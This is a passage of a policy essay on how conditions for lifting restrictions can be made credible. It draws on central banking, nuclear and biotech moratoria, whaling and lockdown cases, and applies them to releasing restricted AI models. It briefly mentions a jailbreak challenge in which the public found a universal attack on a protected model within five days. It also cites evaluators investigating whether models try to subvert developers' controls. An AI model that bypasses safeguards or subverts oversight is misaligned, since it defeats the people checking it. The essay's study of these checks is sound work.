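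The Bank also listed three "knockouts", any of which would cancel the promise. The first was a forecast that inflation would more likely than not be at least half a point above the 2 per cent target in 18 to 24 months. The second was a loss of public confidence that inflation would stay under control in the medium term. The third was a finding by the Bank's financial stability committee that low rates posed a serious threat regulators could not contain by other means.

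The Bank had sensible reasons for choosing unemployment, which is less volatile than some other measures of the economy, rarely revised much, and widely understood. Governor Mark Carney also argued that the threshold would work whether or not productivity recovered, which was the main uncertainty at the time. If productivity did recover, companies could produce more without hiring many people, so unemployment would fall slowly and interest rates would stay low for longer, as they should.

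The forecast was wrong by about two and a half years. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2013) said unemployment was as likely to reach 7 per cent after the third quarter of 2016 as before it. City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported that by November the Bank had brought its expected date forward by 18 months. Unemployment fell below 7 per cent in February 2014, and the guidance ceased to apply, as the Bank of England (2014) confirmed that May.

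Unemployment reached the threshold early because companies hired almost half a million more people while productivity barely improved. Yet the economy still had unused capacity, which the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014) put at 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP. Many people with jobs wanted longer hours, which the unemployment rate doesn't show, and Bank staff had lowered their estimate of the unemployment rate the economy could sustain. Carney's argument had dealt with the uncertainty the Bank knew about, but these other problems were enough to make 7 per cent the wrong threshold.

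An automatic trigger would therefore have raised rates when the Bank thought it too early. Because the Bank had promised only to reconsider, it could wait. It cut the rate to 0.25 per cent in August 2016, restored it to 0.5 per cent in November 2017, and first raised it above 0.5 per cent in August 2018 (Jones, 2018, *Bank of England raises Bank Rate to 0.75%*). That was more than four years after unemployment crossed the threshold.

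The Bank had kept its promise. But a family that took 7 per cent as the signal for higher mortgage rates would have expected them four years too early, so the criterion was a poor guide to what people should prepare for. The exceptions may have weakened it from the start. Market interest rates rose after the announcement, although the Bank wanted to prevent a premature rise. The Bank of England's *Minutes September 2013* (2013) mention the possibility that the exceptions were stricter than some investors had expected, alongside good economic news and rising rates in America.

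The replacement had the opposite fault. In February 2014, the Bank said it would aim to use up the economy's spare capacity over two to three years. Markit's *Bank of England sets out expected course for interest rates* (2014) counted some 18 variables behind that judgement and welcomed the flexibility, since a single indicator could become "a hostage to fortune". But *Carney incorporates spare capacity into forward guidance* (Johnstone, 2014) reported analysts' warnings that the policy was now confusing. Without stated weights, no outsider could combine 18 variables into even a rough date.

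### California's nuclear waste condition

California has barred new nuclear power plants since 1976, pending a solution for nuclear waste. The California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019) leaves the decision to the California Energy Commission, the state agency that licenses large power stations. The commission must find that a means of permanently disposing of high-level waste has been demonstrated and that the federal government has approved it, but a disposal site does not have to be open yet.

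The commission then reports to the state legislature and may start licensing plants after 100 legislative days, unless either house votes to reject the finding. If one does, it must give reasons, and the commission must reconsider. A second positive finding stands unless both houses pass a law to annul it. The drafting is careful because it specifies who makes the finding and what follows from it, and makes a political veto harder the second time.

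The companies that want to build plants, however, can do almost nothing to meet the condition. The federal government is responsible for disposal and was supposed to begin collecting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site, but the Obama administration withdrew its support, for reasons the Government Accountability Office later judged political, not technical. Kaufman explains in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* that federal law still makes Yucca Mountain the first destination for the waste, which prevents the government from turning to another site.

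Fifty years on, the condition remains unmet. According to *AB 2647* (2026), a June analysis by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the Energy Commission has never made the required finding. Two California members of Congress complained that same month that their colleagues were still avoiding permanent disposal, according to E&E News' *California Dems push Congress on nuclear waste* (2026). In November, spent fuel from San Onofre, a plant that closed in 2013, was still stored by the beach, according to CalMatters' *San Onofre’s nuclear waste is stored on the beach* (2026).

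Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the law was for. If the aim was to build no more plants until somebody had dealt with the waste, it has worked. The US Supreme Court accepted an economic version of that aim when it upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), because the lack of a disposal site could lead to unknown costs. Opponents of new reactors still make this argument. But *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that many lawmakers now worry much less about storing spent fuel and more about getting all of the state's electricity from clean sources by 2045, a goal the 1976 condition doesn't take into account.

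The ban also limited the evidence on whether it was still worth keeping. State assembly member Lisa Calderon says California's energy agencies left nuclear power out of the scenarios in their 2021 clean electricity report because of the ban. In February 2026, Calderon introduced a bill that would have let the state approve newer reactor designs, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026). By early May, lawmakers had amended it to require a study instead, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026) announced on September 30 that the bill had become law. The law orders an assessment of what new nuclear plants could contribute and leaves the ban in force.

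Kaufman counts six other states that have fully repealed their moratoria since 2016, most recently New Jersey in April 2026. New Jersey's law, which also dated from the 1970s, required a method of permanent disposal, which the governor's office called "an outdated standard that cannot be met". Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* explains that the state can now approve a plant if it stores its waste safely under federal rules, which a builder can arrange. New Jersey thus lifted its restriction by changing the condition, while the disposal problem remained unsolved.

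The patching criterion for the flaw-finding model has a milder form of the same weakness. The developer can report flaws clearly and even pay people to write patches, but it can't make volunteer maintainers accept them. The criterion should still include patches, because they are part of what makes the model less dangerous. But the developer should also have a second way to qualify that is within its control, such as completing the 119 clean trials of its safeguards described in the previous section, so that it has a reason to invest even if maintainers are slow.

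### Precise criteria and broad ones

Finke notes that criteria that are easier to verify are generally less accurate, because progress in research or in society's resilience is hard to measure unambiguously. Within six months, the Bank of England tried both a precise criterion, which was easy to check but turned out to measure the wrong thing, and a broad one, which covered the right things but was hard for the public to check.

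A precise criterion for relaxing AI restrictions can still be wrong. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten of the test's forbidden questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A rule that released the model after 3,000 hours without such a method would have been clear and checkable, but it would have released the model too early.

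Adding more measures helps only up to a point. If an authority requires five independent results, a model that is safe enough and has a 90 per cent chance of achieving each one has only a 59 per cent chance of achieving all five. If the authority instead weighs the results as it sees fit, the decision again depends on its own judgement.

How much a criterion's flaws matter depends on what happens when it is met. In the earlier worked example, relaxing the restriction gains society 30 if the risk of an accident is 1 per cent and loses 50 if the risk is 5 per cent. If one in ten models that meet the criterion still carries the higher risk, automatic relaxation is worth 22 on average (nine-tenths of 30, minus a tenth of 50). An official with a duty to decide, who spots every dangerous case, would do better only if they wrongly refused fewer than about 19 per cent of the safe ones. Given how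 blame works, many officials would refuse more often than that. But if three in ten models that meet the criterion carry the higher risk, automatic relaxation is worth only 6, and the official can wrongly refuse up to 71 per cent of the safe cases and still do better.

An automatic consequence suits a criterion that people have good reason to trust. Most criteria for AI are currently closer to guesses, so they are better suited to giving the authority a duty to decide once they are met. Part of the consequence can still be automatic. For example, when the share of patched flaws reaches 90 per cent, vetted security professionals could immediately get hosted access to the model. The authority could also be required at that point to decide on general release within 30 days and publish its reasons, so that if it refused, the developer would at least know what was still missing.

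## Independent review bodies

Even when a criterion is well drafted, somebody must decide whether a developer has met it. An official who fears blame or wants a political favour may decide wrongly, so the authority can give an independent review body the decision or a say in it. This body could be a panel of scientists, an agency with its own statute, a court or a private evaluator.

### How delegation makes a promise believable

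The best-known argument for delegation starts from Kydland and Prescott's inflation problem. Workers and employers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect. Once they have signed, the government can temporarily raise employment by letting prices rise faster than expected. Workers anticipate this and ask for higher wages from the start, which cancels the gain in employment.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. People know the banker will resist the temptation to inflate, so they expect less inflation and accept smaller wage rises. Politicians will later complain, sincerely, that interest rates are too high. But they will reappoint the banker, as Rogoff explains in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, because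 this keeps expected inflation down in the next round. The banker's dislike of inflation must have limits, because a banker who cared about nothing else would respond badly to a war or an oil shock.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example, in which the developer builds no safeguards because an official who cares only about society would relax the restrictions either way. Relaxing brings society a benefit of 120, and the expected harm is 20 with safeguards and 100 without. Suppose that a body that gives harm more weight than society does makes the decision instead.

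| Weight on harm | Body's net gain from relaxing, with safeguards | Body's net gain from relaxing, without safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as society) | 100 | 20 | Always relaxes |
| 2 | 80 | −80 | Relaxes only with safeguards |
| 5 | 20 | −380 | Relaxes only with safeguards |
| 7 | −20 | −580 | Never relaxes |

Any weight between 1.2 and 6 gives the developer a reason to build the safeguards. If they cost 40, society ends up with 60 instead of 20. But a weight near the bottom of the range is safer. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks hits before the safeguards are ready, and the benefit of opening the flaw-finding model rises to 400. Relaxing the restriction would then gain society 300. A body with a weight of 2 would agree to relax it, but one with a weight of 5 would count the harm as 500 and refuse.

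The official in the first worked example took all of the blame but only a fifth of the credit, and so would keep the restriction even after the developer had met the condition. A more cautious replacement would do the same, but an insulated review body could keep a promise that a minister in the same position would break. If its members took half the credit and half the blame, and nobody could offer them favours, they would gain 15 by relaxing the restriction when the condition was met and lose 25 by relaxing it when it wasn't.

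Long terms in office provide some insulation. Rogoff adds that they give members more reason to care about their future reputation, and that overlapping terms can do the same for the body as a whole.

Rogoff thinks that delegating to an independent body can work even if the government can revoke the delegation, provided that revoking it takes time. This answers the sceptic's objection, which Rogoff takes seriously, that the body is a "mere veil" because a government can always take back what it has delegated. Hearings and debates may last longer than the temptation to overrule the body. Somebody also has to want the delay, since a unanimous legislature could act at once. An AI review body would probably have defenders who want it, because developers would resist an attempt to overrule a finding in their favour, and safety campaigners would resist an attempt to overrule a finding against developers.

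### The evidence from central banks

In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared central bank independence and economic performance in 16 rich countries. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3 per cent a year in Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, whose central banks were among the least independent. Greater independence did not seem to cause slower growth or higher unemployment.

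Many governments followed the advice. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) cites a count of 266 reforms to central banks' legal independence between 1985 and 2012, of which 77 per cent strengthened it.

It is much less clear that independence caused the low inflation. A public that hates inflation may vote for careful governments and also want an independent bank. Countries often reform their banks after a bad bout of inflation, or because the International Monetary Fund requires it as a loan condition. Some studies that account for more of a country's characteristics find no relationship, and others find one only in rich countries or in certain periods. Baumann and colleagues built a causal model to deal with these problems and did not find strong evidence that long independence necessarily lowers inflation.

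Independence may still help despite their result, because laws are an imperfect measure of it. The economist Carola Binder found that about a tenth of central banks face political pressure on average, and that this pressure is associated with higher inflation. But the case for delegation rests more on theory than on a proven record, even in central banking, the field that has tried it most. An AI review body's performance would also be harder to judge. Statistical agencies publish inflation figures every month, so people can see how a central bank is doing. An AI review body might preside over five years without an accident, and nobody could be sure whether it had been careful or lucky.

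### What the body should judge

How an independent review body works depends on its mandate, who appoints and removes its members, who funds it, what it can examine and publish, and how binding its findings are.

A review body can be asked only to establish the facts, or also to decide how much risk is acceptable. Britain splits these tasks in monetary policy, where the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to meet it. For AI, a legislature could decide that a model may be released once the risk of a serious accident is below 2.5 per cent, and leave the review body to determine whether the risk is that low. This answers much of the objection that unelected experts have no democratic mandate, since they would not choose how much danger the public must accept. The organisation in Finke's proposed treaty would have a wider job, drafting the conditions for relaxation,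 but it would need the member states to accept its draft.

In practice, fact-finding is harder to separate from the decision to release. The same 60 clean trials justified release for an official who started out undecided and refusal for one who started out pessimistic, so experts who only "find the facts" can still determine the outcome. The experts have less room to do so if the legislature also fixes the number and type of trials.

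In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. No settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make structured claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Cotra's point is strongest for loss of control, but an independent body could judge today whether a safeguard blocks a listed set of attacks or whether maintainers have patched a flaw.

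### Who can appoint and fire its members

Rogoff's argument depends on appointing people whose priorities differ from the government's in a known way. Candidates can misrepresent their views, so Rogoff suggests looking at their careers, friends and past statements. For an AI body, this would distinguish a former head of product at a developer from a long-standing campaigner for a pause, though a government would often do better to appoint neither.

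In the United States, dismissal is now the bigger problem. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* that had let Congress protect members of independent agencies from dismissal without cause. The vote was 6 to 3, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). President Trump had fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, telling her that her continued service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. Yet Rogoff's central banker is useful because of a difference in priorities.

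The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that the exception rests on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Congress could still create the agency, but if it held executive power, a president who disliked its decision to keep or lift a restriction could probably replace its members immediately, which would remove the delay that Rogoff relied on.

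Congress and the states still have three options. According to Michigan Public's version of the report (2026), Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power and gave the federal courts as an example. Congress could therefore write a condition into law and let developers sue when they have met it, although judges are slow and know little about AI. States could create their own review bodies, since the ruling concerns the president's powers. Congress could also leave the decision with a cabinet secretary and make an expert body's advice hard to ignore.

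### Advice, explanation or decision

A review body's finding can be advisory, require the authority to comply or publicly explain why it won't, or be binding. Even an advisory finding can change who takes the blame. In the first worked example, once the developer has met the condition, the official would relax the restriction if a published finding shifted more than half of the blame to the review body. Before the condition is met, the official would gain 10 by relaxing the restriction, so criticism for defying a published finding would deter the official if its harm to them exceeded 10.

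A duty to follow or explain makes such criticism more likely. Unlike a binding decision, it also allows a different course if new evidence appears after the body has reported. Two restrictions on biological research that an advisory board helped to loosen show how much influence advice can have.

### Recombinant DNA, 1976 to 1982

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* called K-12. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. After the voluntary moratorium of 1974, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 for the research it funded. The guidelines banned some experiments and required one of four levels of physical containment for the rest. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised the NIH director,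 who made the final decisions.

Two kinds of evidence changed the committee's mind. The first concerned the bacterium, K-12, which survived poorly in the guts of volunteers who swallowed it. In June 1977, infectious disease experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that inserting DNA into K-12 would not turn it into an epidemic pathogen. A few participants complained that the published summary included too little about whether K-12 could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria.

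The second was a direct test of the feared accident. Working under the highest level of containment, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12. Mice that ate the live bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice, but much less efficiently than the virus itself.

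NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978, moved most work with the E. coli strain K-12 to the lowest level of containment in 1980, and replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review in 1982. At each step, researchers gained experience with riskier work before NIH's advisory committee considered the next step.

It was reasonable to worry about capture, since many of the committee's first members were biologists whose field stood to gain. In 1978 the government enlarged the committee and added more members from outside the field. Four years later, the committee rejected a proposal from two eminent biologists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, to make the rules voluntary, so it did not always give researchers what they wanted. No epidemic since then is known to have come from K-12, which suggests that the committee was right about it, although it could also have been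 lucky.

### Gain-of-function research since 2014

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It said the pause would last until it had adopted a policy on such work. The pause stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits that ran to more than 1,000 pages. In May 2016 the board advised that most gain-of-function research needed no new oversight, but that a small subset, likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen, should go through extra review before being funded. The health department adopted a review procedure along these lines, and NIH ended the pause on December 19, 2017.

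The board took 19 months to give its advice, and officials took another 19 to act on it. Requiring them to respond within, say, 90 days might have saved more than a year. The evidence was also weaker than in the recombinant DNA case, because no experiment could show how likely a dangerous virus was to escape from a laboratory. The board therefore judged whether case-by-case review could manage the danger rather than whether it had gone.

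Secrecy then damaged confidence in the new procedure. *Science* reported in 2019 that the health department had approved two bird flu projects without announcing the approvals. The department also had not published its reviewers' names or their reasons.

The board's advice later led to tighter rules, which the government published in May 2024 and planned to put into effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until the White House science office had written a replacement policy. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer. The order gave the office 120 days to write the policy, but the office missed the deadline in early September 2025. Researchers could do nothing to meet the condition, because it depended on officials finishing a document, and no independent body had the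 power to end the suspension.

### What AI evaluators can see and publish

Private evaluators have recently gained more access to AI companies than almost any outsider had before. Until then, they mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing misses dangers from models that companies use internally, as well as weaknesses in the monitoring and procedures around a model.

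In September 2026, several company leaders promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from the non-profit METR had started work on these terms. Its six members have company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

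Deeper access may mean that evaluators learn more but the public has to take more on trust. This effect was already visible on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies, and apart from a few noted exceptions, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

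A second document that METR published the same day bears more directly on promises to relax restrictions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A review body would have to make the same kind of judgment, about whether the facts satisfy a written condition, before a restriction could end.

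This public disagreement is some evidence against the charge of capture, which *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes at length. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR. They may, but few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and a strict rule might leave nobody competent to do it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which is harder to answer.

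Money creates a similar dependence. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but said neither exists yet. It plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

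OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor has a limited task. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside models during training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

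Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing power, equipment and office space. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

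One of those terms bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This would be a serious problem for conditional relaxation, because it covers any model that OpenAI is holding back from release. Transluce could not tell the public whether such a model had met a condition for release. The committee would know, but outsiders would again have to trust OpenAI.

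GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear route for raising concerns. Regular reports, unlike a single six-week visit, would suit a condition that has to hold for several months in a row, such as the patching criterion in the previous section.

### None of them can lift a restriction

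Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. At present, each company chooses how much influence to give those findings, and the public bodies have little more power than embedded evaluators.

| Body | Who controls its access | What its finding leads to |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Developers, by agreement | Advice within the Commerce Department |
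| UK AI Security Institute | Developers, by agreement | Advice and published research |
| EU Scientific Panel | The European Commission, which can demand information | An alert or advice to the Commission |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | A public report, with redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Reports to the company and, in part, the public |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | State law | An annual audit |

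The American centre and the British institute have government money and strong technical staff, but both are part of departments that answer to ministers or a cabinet secretary. Their researchers tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards, yet Commerce Secretary Lutnick alone decided when to withdraw the export controls on it.

The EU panel has the clearest role in law. The Commission selects its members, who must be independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then investigate and restrict the model. The panel can also advise on whether a model belongs in the strictest category, which could help a developer get out of it. But it has no power to declare that a danger has passed, and its advice depends on the information it receives. *The EU AI Act Newsletter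 #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asking the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

Illinois's law is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can report that a company has fallen short, but they do not license models. A yearly audit would also come too late for restrictions as short as those on the Mythos-class models.

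Giving these bodies a role in relaxation would require few institutional changes. Congress could require the commerce secretary either to lift a control within 30 days of the American centre finding that the developer has met the published condition, or to publish reasons for keeping it. The secretary would still make the decision, so the ruling in *Slaughter* should not be an obstacle. However, the centre's staff also work for the secretary, who could press them to delay the finding. A deadline for the finding, and a right for the developer to take the same evidence to an outside evaluator, would make that harder.

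A company could do something similar without any law by promising to keep a model restricted until an evaluator such as METR publicly finds that a stated condition has been met. Because the release would then depend on that finding, the company would have a much stronger reason to pressure the evaluator. Before making such a promise, it would need to give up its power to end the evaluator's access or choose what the evaluator redacts.

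## Scheduled reassessment and automatic expiry

A review body's favourable finding does little for a developer if the authority never has to act on it. In the gain-of-function case, officials took 19 months to respond to advice they had asked for. One remedy is to write a date for reassessment or expiry into the restriction.

### Duties to review and sunset clauses

If an authority is only required to review a restriction by a certain date, the restriction continues even if the authority never finishes the review. Under a sunset clause, the restriction ends unless the authority renews it.

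The difference matters because most decisions need several parties to agree, so any one of them can keep the default in place by refusing. Suppose that changing a law takes two legislative chambers and a president, and that each is equally likely to want the restriction kept or ended, whatever the others want. With a duty to review, the restriction ends only if all three want to end it, which happens one time in eight, so it survives 87.5 per cent of the time. With a sunset clause, it survives only if all three want to keep it, which happens 12.5 per cent of the time.

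A sunset clause still achieves little if renewal requires very little evidence, as with anti-dumping duties.

### How long a renewable restriction lasts

Suppose a restriction runs for five years at a time, and the authority renews it at each review with a probability of 0.8. The first term is certain, the second has a probability of 0.8, the third 0.64, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the restriction lasts five terms, or 25 years, on average. About half of such restrictions end within 15 years, but about one in nine lasts more than 50.

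| Chance of renewal at each review | Average number of terms | Average length with five-year terms | Average length with one-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 10 years | 2 years |
| 80 per cent | 5 | 25 years | 5 years |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 50 years | 10 years |
| 95 per cent | 20 | 100 years | 20 years |

In the example with two chambers and a president, the restriction would last 40 years on average under a duty to review and less than six under a sunset clause.

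Shorter terms help less than the last column suggests. Officials who review a restriction every year see less change between reviews than officials who review it every five years, so they are more likely to renew it each time. A restriction reviewed yearly still lasts 25 years on average if the chance of renewal at each review is 96 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of renewal never changes. That chance ought to fall as evidence of safety accumulates, and a legislature can make it fall by requiring a larger majority at each review. If the chance were 80 per cent at the first review, then 60, 40, 20 and zero, a restriction with five-year terms would last about 12.5 years on average, half as long as if it had stayed at 80 per cent.

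### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, adopted its moratorium on July 23, 1982. EBSCO gives the vote as 25 to 7, with five abstentions, over the objections of the eight countries that still had whaling industries. *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The commission also undertook to make a "comprehensive assessment" of the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and then to "consider" setting other limits.

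The assessment was still under way in 1993. By 1994, the commission had adopted the Revised Management Procedure, a scientific method for calculating how many whales countries could safely catch. *Whales for missiles*, an article in the animal advocacy newspaper Animal People, predicted that the moratorium might end in less than a year. But governments never agreed on the wider scheme that the procedure belonged to, which would have included inspections.

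*Another close call for the whaling moratorium* (Herro) reports that in June 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the moratorium "no longer necessary". The moratorium stayed in place because the whaling convention requires three-quarters of the votes to lift it, not two-thirds as Herro says. With 65 countries voting, supporters needed 49 votes, so 17 opponents were enough to stop them. The same rule had made the moratorium hard to adopt, but it protected the moratorium once it was in force.

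The commission technically broke only the deadline, since it had promised to consider new limits and did so for years. Many members had come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, a respectable position that no count of whales could change. Countries that wanted to hunt found other ways. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection. Japan hunted under an exception for scientific research, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

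### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

In November 2005, 55.6 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, according to Times Higher Education (2005). The ban expires automatically unless Parliament extends it, which Parliament has done five times.

| Extension | New end date | Main reason or context |
|---|---|---|
| First | November 2013 | A research programme had not finished |
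| Second | End of 2017 | Parliament was debating farm policy for 2014 to 2017 |
| Third | End of 2021 | Rules for separating modified and other crops were not ready |
| Fourth | End of 2025 | Rules for new breeding methods were not ready |
| Fifth | End of 2030 | The government was still drafting a law on those methods |

The Swiss government's *GMO-free agriculture* explains that the research programme was due to report in mid-2012. The programme found no health or environmental risks specific to genetic engineering, but Parliament still extended the ban. After that, the reasons for keeping the ban mostly concerned legislation that the government had not finished. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* describes a plan to work out how to protect ordinary crops and consumers' freedom of choice.

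During the fourth extension, the lower house voted 144 to 27 to continue the ban and rejected proposals to exempt gene-edited plants, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. But Parliament told the government to propose, by mid-2024, a risk-based way to authorise new breeding methods, according to *Gene Technology Act*. In September 2024, the government announced that it would draft a special law and hoped to present it in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*.

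A parliamentary committee wanted to extend the ban only to the end of 2027, but the government argued for a five-year extension, and parliament approved it. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports a lower-house vote of 153 to 42, and Swissinfo reported no votes against in the upper house. The Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* confirms that the ban now runs to the end of 2030.

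The ban will then be 25 years old, the same as the average in the example above. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance, five in a row happen about a third of the time, so the Swiss record is not especially surprising.

Either chamber could have ended the ban by refusing to extend it, but neither wanted to. The ban also has little effect on most people, because companies can still sell genetically modified food and animal feed, and researchers can run field trials. In 2016, the government said it would prepare a legal framework for growing these crops if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest. Those two conditions were closer to the real condition for relaxing the ban than anything in the 2005 vote, and a seed company could not meet them by proving that a crop was safe.

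### England's lockdown

On February 22, 2021, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a plan to lift England's coronavirus restrictions in four steps. The UK government's *COVID-19 Response Spring 2021* (2021) lists four tests that ministers would apply before each step. The tests were that vaccination was going well, that vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths, that infections did not threaten to overwhelm hospitals, and that new variants of the virus had not fundamentally changed the risks.

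Each step also had an earliest possible date. In his speech, transcribed by Rev (2021), Johnson gave May 17 for reopening indoor hospitality and June 21 for ending most remaining restrictions. The steps had to be at least five weeks apart. According to the UK government's *COVID-19 Response Spring 2021 Summary* (2021), four weeks would let the data show the effect of the previous step, and the fifth would give people notice of the next one.

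The tests were poor criteria because they had no numerical thresholds and the government judged its own compliance. Even so, ministers kept to the dates for the first three steps. By June, the more transmissible Delta variant was spreading, a risk the fourth test was meant to cover. Ministers postponed the last step by four weeks, to July 19, and promised to decide on July 12 whether to proceed, as the UK government's *COVID-19 Response Summer 2021* (2021) sets out. They went ahead on July 19 because, although infections were still high, vaccines were keeping many infected people out of hospital.

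Johnson had wanted the plan to be "cautious, but also irreversible", according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.K.'s Johnson sets out plan for full economic reopening in June*. It was nearly irreversible, though England brought back some milder restrictions that December because of another variant, Omicron, and dropped them early in 2022.

### Why the three cases ended differently

| | Whaling | Swiss crops | English lockdown |
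|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts by the date | Ban continues | Ban ends | Restrictions continue until the regulations expire |
| Decision needed to change that | Three-quarters of votes cast | Majority in both chambers | Decision by ministers |
| Time for useful evidence to arrive | Years | Years | Weeks |
| Cost of missing the date | Low for most members | Low | High and obvious |
| Result | In force since 1986 | Extended five times | Lifted four weeks late |

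The default mattered a great deal for whaling. If the moratorium had been set to expire in 1990 unless a three-quarters vote renewed it, the whaling countries and their allies might well have been able to block renewal. The default mattered much less in Switzerland, where large majorities wanted the ban. A sunset clause helps opponents of a restriction mainly when they have enough allies to block its renewal.

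English ministers could take each step without a new vote in Parliament, so no minority could hold it up. Delay required a vote, because the regulations behind the remaining restrictions were due to expire on June 30 and Parliament had to approve an extension. Ministers got fresh figures every day that were directly relevant to their tests. Evidence also became available in the other two cases, but by then many of the people voting no longer considered the question it addressed decisive.

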